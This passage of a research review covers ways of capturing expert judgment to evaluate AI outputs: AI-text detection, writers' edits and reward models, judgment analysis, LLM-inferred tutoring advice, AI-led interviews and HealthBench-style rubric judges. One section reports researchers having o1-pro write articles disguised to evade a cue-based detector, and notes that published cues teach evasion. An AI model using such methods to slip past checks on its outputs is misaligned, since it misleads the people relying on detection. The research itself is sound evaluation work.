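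The guidebook did not help o1, a related model, when the researchers used it as the detector. Without the guidebook, o1 found 95 of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged 8 human ones. With it, o1 found only 70 and flagged no human ones. (These are totals for the five batches, because some of the paper's overall percentages for o1 don't match its figures for each batch.)

The same written cues therefore made one model more likely to label text as AI-written and the other less likely. The guidebook's vocabulary list may be part of the reason, because its about 100 words include "life", "health", "role" and "key", which also appear in many human-written articles. An experienced reader has a sense of how many such words are too many. Militello's framework for nurses stated how many signs should prompt a call to the doctor, but a list of suspicious words gives the model no such threshold.

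### Articles written to avoid the listed cues

Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to o1-pro and instructed it to write articles that would fool a detector following the guidebook. GPT-4o missed almost all of these articles, which are the disguised ones in the table. Publishing a list of cues for AI writing therefore also shows people how to avoid them.

Four of the five experts nevertheless found at least 26 of the 30 disguised articles each. They may have used cues they had never listed. For example, they noticed that these articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists do. Or o1-pro may have followed its instructions imperfectly and left traces of the listed cues that the experts could detect and GPT-4o could not. In either case, GPT-4o couldn't do everything the experts could, even with the guidebook.

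Removing every cue that experts name from faulty outputs tests whether their list of cues is complete. If they can still identify the outputs as faulty, the list is missing something, and an interviewer can ask about the cases they still catch.

The fifth expert identified 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. The reader mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the previous two batches, but in 67% of those for the ordinary o1-pro articles and 83% of those for the disguised ones. As with forecasters facing a new weather model, a change in the system had made a cue unreliable, and without feedback the reader could not find this out.

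Another expert, who relied more than the others on vocabulary and had never used Claude, found 24 of the 30 Claude articles but also flagged 9 of the 30 human ones. A hospital or company that depends on one expert's cues would risk this kind of failure. Regular tests on new models' outputs would reveal it, as long as the testers know the correct label for each output.

### Detectors that learned from examples

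Pangram is a commercial detector trained on examples of human and AI writing. The version built to handle disguised text found 149 of the 150 AI articles, as many as the experts did by majority vote, but it wrongly flagged 4 human articles and the experts flagged none. Training doesn't guarantee this accuracy, since GPTZero, another commercial detector, found only 14 of the 30 disguised articles.

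Later research also favors training. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on nearly 100,000 texts labeled as human or AI. About 20,000 of these came with an explanation written by GPT-5, which the researchers kept only if it led to the right label. The trained model classified 95% of test texts correctly. Five much larger models that received only instructions, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were correct on 53% to 73%. The trained model's accuracy stayed above 90% on texts from four models and three subject areas that were absent from its training.

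The complication is that newer models seem to need much less help. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 models to classify 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts. The models received no guidebook and no examples:

| Models used as detectors | Average accuracy | AI texts by 2026 models found | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 52% | 18% | 13% |
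| 2024–25 | 61% | 52% | 37% |
| 2026 | 94% | 87% | 4% |

The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99% of the time. If these results hold more widely, a guidebook that slightly improved a 2024 model may add little to a current one. But the texts by 2026 models were the hardest to detect, and nobody had disguised any of the texts.

This is hard to reconcile with the poor scores of slightly older models in Su's study, though the difference in texts probably explains much of the discrepancy. Su and colleagues included very short stories and human texts that a model had reworded, whereas Yuan and colleagues mostly asked for 150 to 300 words of original prose.

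Both studies also found models drawing opposite conclusions from the same cue. In Su's study, the trained model cited the simple sentences in a five-sentence human-written story as evidence of a human author, while GPT-5.2 cited them as evidence of AI. In Yuan's study, an older DeepSeek model interpreted a text's details and coherence as human, while a newer one interpreted them as machine-like. Yuan and colleagues warn that such explanations may be justifications that the models produce after deciding. Nisbett and Wilson had the same concern about people's explanations, so a model's stated cues need testing as much as an expert's do.

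Developers can train a detector of this kind without any experts, because they know which texts a model wrote. They have no such record of which sentences are badly written, so they have to rely on people's judgment to identify those.

### Eighteen writers and 8,035 edits

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) first asked eight writers with training in creative writing to edit 200 AI-written paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. The writers used about 50 descriptions, such as "fluff", "hackneyed" and "show don't tell". The researchers merged these into seven categories and kept only those that at least four writers had contributed to.

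Eighteen writers then edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction by three language models. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and assigned each to a category:

| Category | What the writers corrected |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused words, such as "seemed to amplify" for "amplified" |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions |
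| Unnecessary exposition | Explanations of what the reader could already infer |
| Cliché | Overused images and phrases |
| Purple prose | Elaborate language that distracts from the story |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a scene needed particulars |
| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between past and present |

The first four categories account for 83% of the edits. The writers chose "other" only ten times, so the list covered almost everything they wanted to change. They rated the three models' writing about equally and made similar kinds of corrections to each.

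An edit records more than a complaint because it includes the faulty passage, its exact location and a better version. The writer can provide all of this without stating a rule. A pathologist's correction of a patient report is similar, except that the pathologist also had to pick the feature that justified the change.

### Agreement about where the fault lies

Three of the writers independently edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the researchers measured how much the writers' marked passages overlapped. The average precision was 0.57, which means roughly that 57% of the text one writer marked was also marked by another. Precision fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category.

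Dividing 0.23 by 0.57 suggests that writers who marked the same passage gave it the same category about 40% of the time. If they had picked categories at random, in the same proportions as in the whole collection, they would have agreed about 20% of the time. So the writers shared some understanding of what the categories meant, but not much.

For example, all three writers marked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but they gave different reasons. Two called it a cliché and one called it unnecessary exposition. Both labels make sense, since a worn-out comparison often adds nothing the reader needs.

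The researchers then showed three language models some examples of marked paragraphs and asked them to mark new ones:

| | Overlap in place | Overlap in place and category |
|---|---|---|
| Between writers | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 examples | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25 examples | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, 5 examples | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, 25 examples | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The best models came fairly close to the writers in precision, and giving models 25 examples helped no more than giving them 5. But precision doesn't count the faults a model misses, so these figures don't show what share of the faults the models found. Writers also made so many edits in paragraphs of about 200 words that some of the overlap must be due to chance.

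Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found a similar pattern among professional copy editors. The editors marked low-quality passages in the news articles from Russell's experiment and in short answers to questions, and the overlap between pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. But they hardly agreed on whether a text as a whole was slop, with kappa between −0.12 and 0.11. They agreed somewhat more on the news articles alone.

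A language model with the editors' instructions did badly at finding the same passages. The researchers gave GPT-5 the full guide that the editors had used. Only 14% of the text it marked was text that the editors had marked, and it found only 11% of what they had marked. Up to five examples made little difference. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the editors' annotations reached 32% and 30%, which is better but still poor. (Shaib's measure differs from Chakrabarty's, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o.)

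Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict from simple measures whether an editor would call a text slop. Measures of grammatical structure worked better than measures of vocabulary, though neither worked well. The researchers note that people often struggle to notice grammatical structure consciously. The editors may therefore have responded partly to something missing from their own guide, as radiologists responded to a texture they could not locate.

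### Training a model on edits

For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu then trained several reward models, which score a text's quality, on paragraphs from before and after editing, along with the writers' scores. The best one was trained on this material alone, without the categories or any explanation of what was wrong.

They tested it on five collections of paired texts for which people had already picked the better one. This table shows how often the reward model, GPT-4o with five examples and the Pangram detector made the same choice:

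| Texts compared | Reward model | GPT-4o, 5 examples | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text and human text | 99.8% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Long pieces by people and AI | 80.6% | 68.8% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 40.3% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers rated by the public | 51.0% | 55.5% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 54.3% | 65.0% |

Without examples, GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, worse than guessing, largely because it favored AI writing over human writing. Five examples raised the average to 54.3%, and adding more did not raise it further. Training on the edits worked much better than showing the model a few of them.

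More than half of the reward model's 20-point lead over GPT-4o comes from the first row, where Pangram did just as well by detecting which text was AI-written. On pairs of human texts, the reward model was no better than GPT-4o. It may have learned mainly to penalize the habits of AI writing, which is most of what the writers had corrected. But it clearly beat Pangram on edited drafts, so it had learned more than how to tell whether a text came from an AI or a human.

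The researchers then checked whether the reward model's scores were useful to experts. Language models wrote 100 drafts and produced 20 edited versions of each, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked this version alongside the original draft and an edited version picked at random. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. Between any two versions, the writers preferred the higher-scoring one 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point.

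This is better evidence of transfer than the guidebook experiment, because the trained model helped produce writing that other experts preferred. It also shows that finding faults is only part of an editor's skill. In the earlier study, language models rewrote some paragraphs where writers had found faults and others where the models had found them. Writers gave both kinds of rewrite the same average rank, 1.99, so using faults found by writers did not improve the models' edits. The writers' own edits ranked better, at about 1.5, and the unedited drafts ranked worse, at about 2.5.

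The writers who edited the paragraphs and those who judged the results had similar backgrounds, mostly American graduate programs in creative writing. The reward model did no better than chance at predicting which chatbot answers the public preferred. The public's ratings may be noisy, or people who want an answer from a chatbot may care about different things than novelists do.

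## Mathematics tutors whose know-how was inferred from their replies

The reward model trained on writers' edits learned some of their judgment without anyone stating a rule, but nobody can read what it learned. Other researchers have tried to produce a readable account of expertise from what experts do rather than what they say about it. Psychologists have done this since the 1960s with equations that imitate an expert's ratings. In 2026, researchers had a language model read experienced teachers' replies to children's mistakes and write advice for mathematics tutors. They compared the advice with a framework based on interviews with teachers.

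### An equation that imitates an expert

Psychologists call the older approach judgment analysis. It usually works like this:

1. The researcher describes every case with the same set of numbers, such as test scores. These are the cues.
2. The expert rates each case.
3. A linear regression finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the expert's ratings.

The resulting equation is a model of the judge. Judgment analysts fit it to the expert's ratings, whereas statisticians who correct weather models fit the same kind of regression to the observed weather. Judgment analysts can therefore build a model even when nobody knows the right answers, which could be useful for AI outputs that are hard to check.

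Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, doubted that such an equation explains how an expert thinks, but noted little controversy about how well it predicts her judgments.

### The lens model equation

Researchers need some cases with known outcomes to find out how accurate the expert and the model are. The lens model equation then divides the expert's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

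Each letter is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In this invented example, a doctor rates how serious the errors are in 200 AI-written reports, and a later audit finds how serious they really were. The cues are features that a program can measure, such as how many numbers in a report are missing from the patient's record.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
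| r | How closely the doctor's ratings match the audit | 0.68 |
| Rₑ | How well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the audit | 0.80 |
| Rₛ | How well a linear combination of the cues predicts the doctor's ratings | 0.85 |
| G | How closely the predictions of those two linear models match each other | 0.90 |
| C | How closely the parts of the audit and the ratings that the two models fail to predict match each other | 0.20 |

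The doctor's accuracy is therefore:

r = (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.527) = 0.612 + 0.063 ≈ 0.68

The model of the doctor applies the same weights every time, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ, or 0.72, which is higher than that of the doctor it imitates. People lack this consistency, and Goldberg attributed the random errors in clinicians' judgments to boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions.

C reflects the doctor's useful knowledge that the model leaves out, including tacit knowledge. She may respond to something nobody measured, as the neonatal nurses responded to the "look of the baby", or recognize a combination of signs that are harmless separately, which a weighted sum can't represent. If this knowledge is sound, C will be positive, because she will tend to rate a report as worse than her model does when its errors really are worse than the cues suggest.

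In the example, this knowledge raises the doctor's accuracy by only 0.06, while inconsistency lowers it by 0.11. If the other values stayed the same, C would have to be above 0.34 for her to beat the model. But a low C doesn't prove that an expert knows little beyond the listed cues, because her random errors are also part of what the model fails to predict, and they weaken the correlation.

An interviewer could use the model to choose which cases to ask about. When the doctor's rating is far from the model's prediction, she either made a slip or noticed something the model doesn't account for. If she rates the report the same way weeks later, a slip is less likely, and the interviewer can ask what she noticed.

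### Models that outperform their judges

Goldberg tested these models on a task that clinicians thought was too subtle for a simple equation. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Many clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores. Goldberg built a linear model of each psychologist from that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

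Twenty-five of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The improvement was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologists, so the improvement wasn't just a result of testing the models on the cases used to build them.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than the typical model, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of this average scored 0.33, so modeling no longer helped. Modeling helps mainly by removing random error, and averaging had already removed most of it. Neither method corrects a mistaken belief that the experts share. An equation fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46.

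Later research broadly supports Goldberg's finding, though less strongly for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies to test bootstrapping, which means replacing a judge with a model of the judge. The models outperformed the people they imitated on 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero. Models of people forecasting temperature and precipitation were no more accurate than the people themselves. Camerer had earlier concluded from a mathematical analysis, in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), that such models should improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

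A model can outperform an expert without capturing much of the expert's skill. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear models with random weights outperformed real judges, provided that each cue had a consistent relationship with the outcome. In such cases, the useful knowledge is mostly which cues to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and the exact weights add little.

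### A framework from interviews with teachers

A tutor's reply to a child is text, not a rating, so a regression can't directly imitate a tutor. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with interviews instead. They had transcripts of online sessions in which novice tutors taught mathematics to children in the first to fifth grades. In one session, a child answered that 15 − 6 was 11, and the tutor replied, "That was a good effort." An experienced teacher rewrote the reply to have the child count down six numbers from 15.

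Two experienced teachers rewrote many such replies and met one of the researchers every week to discuss them. The discussions covered what the teachers had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. From these, the researchers developed a framework with three steps, and two other teachers checked that they could use it:

1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misread question.
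2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem.
3. Identify the purpose of the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the child.

The researchers then tested whether the framework helped language models reply to children's mistakes. Teachers recruited online compared each new reply with the novice tutor's original, without knowing who or what had written it. They scored the new reply from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better) on four qualities, including usefulness and care. These are the averages for experts and GPT-4:

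| New reply written by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, making its own decisions at each step | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, given a teacher's decisions for that conversation | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, without the framework | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, given random decisions | 0.26 |

The framework helped GPT-4 considerably. GPT-4 did as well with its own decisions as with a teacher's, so it didn't need an expert to diagnose each mistake. But the decisions had to suit the conversation, since random ones made the replies worse. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 would improve just by reasoning about the mistake before replying, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reasoning rather than the framework.

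Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the framework condenses the teachers' knowledge and may leave some of it out. They also did not test whether children learned more from the better replies.

### Advice inferred from 320 conversations

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used the same transcripts to test whether a language model could find what the interviews had missed. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with the novice tutor's reply and an experienced teacher's reply to the same mistake. Like the pairs of original and edited paragraphs, the paired replies showed what an expert would change. The researchers asked GPT-4o to work out the teachers' thinking and write it as a series of decisions.

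GPT-4o produced a list of eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example that corrects the mistake.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the student understands.
8. End with encouragement.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote advice without seeing any conversations, and separate advice that was based on the conversations but limited to three steps, like the interview framework.

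In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of advice to reply to mistakes in 122 other conversations. GPT-4o also graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three grades.

In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes. Beforehand, most received one kind of advice and three examples that explained how to apply it, while a control group saw the same examples without advice or explanations. GPT-4o graded the replies only for usefulness and caring. The researchers subtracted each grade from the grade for an experienced teacher's reply to the same mistake, so a smaller gap means a better reply.

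| Advice | First study: GPT-4o's improvement over no advice | Second study: novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Interview framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The eight-step advice beat the interview framework by 0.246 points in the first study and by 0.517 in the second. Novices who received the advice scored about the same as the experienced teachers. Cho and colleagues interpret this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, and as a sign that language models can recover some of this untold knowledge.

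### Whether GPT-4o explained the experts better

Most of the advantage over the interview framework came from a more caring tone. In the first study, the eight-step advice raised the grade for caring by 0.448 points, for sounding human by 0.119 and for usefulness by 0.170, though the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). In the second study, the advice closed the gap in caring by 0.818 points more than the framework did, but the difference in usefulness could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.646).

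A caring tone is valuable when teaching children, but the advice that produced it hardly needed to be inferred from experts. The first step on the eight-step list is to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices given the list began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". Novice tutors in the original transcripts already used stock phrases like these. Wang and colleagues had also found that GPT-4's lower-rated replies tended to praise the student's effort without engaging with the mistake.

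Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tips on correcting students, taken from two university websites rather than from these teachers. Replies based on these tips scored about as well overall as those based on the eight-step advice. The general tips did at least as well on caring, but the eight-step advice scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness. This advantage in usefulness is the best sign that GPT-4o learned something about teaching mathematics from the conversations, although any advice written specifically for mathematics might have an advantage over general tips.

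The form of the advice may also explain part of the result. The interview framework, which Wang and colleagues had designed for recording decisions, lists 29 options, such as "Encourage the student", under three headings. GPT-4o's list gives full instructions that a beginner can follow in order. When GPT-4o had to fit its advice into three steps, its advantage over the interview framework was no longer significant in either study. Having the teachers write instructions for beginners, or having an editor turn the framework into instructions, would be a fairer test of what experts can explain.

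The interview framework may not have helped the novices, so it is a fairly weak baseline. Their gap to the experts was about half as large with the framework as with no advice, but this reduction was not significant at the usual 5% level in one of the researchers' analyses.

The grading is another reason for caution, because GPT-4o wrote the advice, wrote the replies in the first study and graded them. It scored replies based on the eight-step advice 0.675 points higher than the experienced teachers' own replies, which it rated almost the same as its replies without any advice. The human graders in Wang's experiment clearly preferred the teachers' replies to GPT-4's. This contrast suggests that GPT-4o and teachers grade replies by different criteria, although GPT-4o is a newer model and Cho and colleagues used a stricter definition of usefulness.

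The researchers repeated the grading with Grok 4 Fast and the whole first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The advice based on conversations still beat the interview framework, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o favoring its own writing. But language models can share a bias, as the two AI judges of literature reviews seemed to do. The interview framework did better with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model.

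Eight people who had tutored mathematics also graded 40 of the replies. Their rankings correlated well with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54), so GPT-4o was better at judging how caring a reply was than how useful it was. The 40 replies were spread across all the conditions, so there were too few from each to tell from the tutors' grades which advice was best.

Even reliable grades would not fully test the claim in the paper's title. A good explanation of an expert should predict what she will do, including which mistakes she answers with a hint and which with a worked example. Goldberg's models predicted a particular person's judgments, but Cho and colleagues instead measured whether the advice led to highly graded replies. When a child said that Mike had 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4, an experienced teacher praised the attempt and suggested drawing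 the cookies and erasing three. The eight-step list doesn't explain why she chose a drawing.

Researchers could test this with the transcripts they already have. They could give people or language models each kind of advice and a new mistake, then ask them to predict which strategy an experienced teacher would choose. Whichever advice led to better predictions would be the better explanation.

Cho and colleagues show that a language model can quickly turn a collection of experts' work into advice that beginners can use. Advice based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, while advice based on more conversations produced consistently high grades. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o was learning how the teachers made decisions and not just copying their style, but a consistent style could also take several examples to learn.

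### Interviews conducted by language models

A language model can also ask the questions, which would make interviews much cheaper because interviewers' time is one of the main costs of cognitive task analysis. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach used ChatGPT to interview people and organize what they said into an ontology, a structured list of the concepts in a field and the relationships between them.

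According to Johnson's summary of the results in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI-led interviews took 10 minutes and the human-led ones took 35. Ontologies based on the AI-led interviews lacked about 20–30% of the concepts in those based on the human-led interviews, because human interviewers' follow-up questions brought out more. The shorter interviews may explain some of the difference.

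Johnson also reports that, on average, the expert had never mentioned 19–32% of the AI-generated content. Such additions are a serious problem for elicitation even if they are true, because an interview is meant to capture what the expert knows beyond what is already written down, and a language model may fill the gaps with textbook knowledge. A developer could guard against this by requiring every entry to cite the part of the transcript that supports it.

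Other studies have found smaller differences, but in easier interviews. *AInterviewer* (2026) randomly assigned university students to chat with a trained human interviewer or an AI one about how they seek help with their studies. The AI-led interviews produced much more text because the AI took less time to write each question. The human-led interviews scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 compared with 3.5), but the difference was not significant. Follow-up questions probably matter more for an expert, who may struggle to say what made her suspicious, than for students, who can easily describe how they ask for help.

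*MimiTalk* (2025) compared AI-led and human-led interviews about using AI in academic research. The AI-led interviews were more systematic, while the human-led ones were richer in context and brought out differences between disciplines. This could put AI interviewers at a disadvantage when an expert's most useful remark is a digression, such as an exception nobody thought to ask about.

None of this shows how a language model compares with a highly skilled interviewer. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI with people who had basic training, and it warns against concluding that AI can replace experts, who build trust and adjust their questions as new themes emerge. Its interviews took place by text chat and left out the usual friendly introduction, which probably hurt the human interviewers more than the AI. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI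 interviewers for short, focused, low-risk work, but did not test whether their interviews were as rich or accurate as human ones.

A critical decision interview is harder than that because the interviewer has to pursue vague answers such as "the baby didn't look right". The standard probes are written down, so a current language model could use them. Researchers could test how well it does by having AI and human interviewers question experts about similar incidents for the same length of time, then comparing how many problems beginners detect using the cues from each set of interviews.

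## Experts' grading criteria given to LLM judges

Experts can write a rubric that describes what a good reply contains, so that a language model, called an LLM judge, can grade other models' replies. Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Atomic rubrics leave the least to the judge's discretion, so they depend most on experts being able to write down what they look for.

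### How criteria become a score

OpenAI's HealthBench is a collection of atomic rubrics for grading medical answers. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused 41,180 of these criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. It reports that 85% were specific to one conversation and about 30% described something an answer should avoid.

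Scoring works like this:

1. Physicians write the criteria for a conversation and give each one points, positive for something a good answer does and negative for something harmful.
2. The judge reads the conversation and the answer, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Developers usually ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that one decision doesn't influence the next.
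3. A program adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones.
4. The program divides this sum by the total of the positive points.

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduces the physicians' rubric for a message from a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit. She asks what to do if there are complications. Suppose that a chatbot tells her to have the staff arrange a transfer and lists the warning signs, but also explains a maneuver for freeing the baby's shoulders that she couldn't perform on herself. This invented answer would score as follows:

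| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that staff will arrange an urgent transfer | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Advises working with staff to get immediate transport | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Considers the limited resources and advises seeking outside help | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Mentions serious warning signs, such as heavy bleeding | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| Stresses that time is critical | 9 | Yes | 9 |
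| Four other positive criteria, such as what to do if the umbilical cord slips out first | 29 | No | 0 |
| Advises maneuvers that a person in labor can't do herself | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Four other negative criteria, such as recommending unproven herbal treatments | −40 | No | 0 |

The positive criteria are worth 75 points, so the answer scores 36/75, or 48%. The first three criteria reward much the same advice and are worth 28 points together. One of the other negative criteria deducts 10 points if the answer omits that advice. Such overlap gives a piece of advice extra weight, whether or not the physicians intended it.

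### How often judges agree with physicians

To check whether an LLM judge could apply HealthBench's criteria, 186 physicians graded answers on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 grades. Usually two physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

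Researchers usually report agreement as a macro-F1 score. F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" decisions that are right with the share of the criteria really met that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a perfect judge scores 1. It is stricter than accuracy. In HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' grades were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

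That is a good result for a judge that can grade thousands of answers an hour, but the check didn't cover the much larger number of criteria physicians wrote for single conversations. The physicians' own disagreements also limit how well any judge can do. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so the disagreements didn't come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the case or on chance. When a conversation left out information that a physician would want, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. People who write test conversations could therefore avoid some disagreements by including more details about the patient.

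Other medical rubrics give similar or better results. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians make 82,500 decisions each and reports macro-F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.84 for its judge. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested judges on 52 of HealthBench's English cases. The judges scored about 0.67 against the physicians, below the 0.73 that the physicians scored against each other.

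These studies measure agreement when the judge already has the criteria. Testing whether the criteria help requires comparing the same judge with and without them. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a project in which GPT-4o graded answers to medical questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error was 1.20 with the first set of instructions, 0.94 with examples that experts had graded, and 0.62 with scoring guidelines for the field. The developers repeatedly revised the instructions using only 94 questions and answers, so the error on new questions may be higher than 0.62.

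Specific criteria seem to help more than general ones. Dhole asked several LLM judges to choose between a physician's answer and a bad one. The judges did best with criteria for the particular conversation, though 37 criteria shared across conversations were better than none. Both answers often met the broader criteria, which produced ties. However, the bad answers were quite easy to recognize because a model had written them to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

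### Criteria written by people and by models

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have the judge write its own criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much less accurate this makes the judge. It used 1,147 difficult pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In many pairs the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and in others its reasoning was faulty in ways its conclusion didn't reveal.

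For each pair, two annotators independently wrote a few yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer combined them. They worked from the user's request alone, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answer they preferred. The judges then chose between the answers without criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human ones. These are the results for five of the seven judges:

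| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without criteria, two of the seven judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because the pairs included so many bad answers that looked good. All seven scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves. The advantage was about as large for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so up to early 2026 more capable models were not catching up with people at writing criteria, though current models might be.

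Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' criteria with the human ones. Depending on the method, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The most successful method started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the human ones. These unmatched criteria did little to help the judges, though some may have been reasonable.

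The missing criteria often concerned something the user hadn't said. One user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate instead of guessing. The model's rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that requested the rate. Another user wanted code to translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The annotators rewarded an answer that stated this, but the model's rubric penalized it as incomplete.

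This helps explain why more computation didn't close the gap. A model can generate many more criteria that are all based on the assumption that the task is possible. When GPT-4o-mini drew on 32 of its own attempts at a rubric instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their criteria didn't reliably help either. By contrast, two human criteria per pair raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

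The comparison somewhat favors the human criteria. Several people worked on each rubric, and the researchers tested some of the rubrics on other answers to check that they separated good answers from bad ones. The models' criteria got no such review. The gap is also larger on these difficult pairs than it would be on ordinary ones. The human criteria in these examples require careful thought about what a user needs, not the specialized knowledge of a neurologist or a nurse.

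Even with human criteria, the judges were wrong at least about 15% of the time. In one case, a user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Rubric writers may therefore need to mark which criteria an answer must meet to be acceptable.

### Borrowing criteria from similar cases

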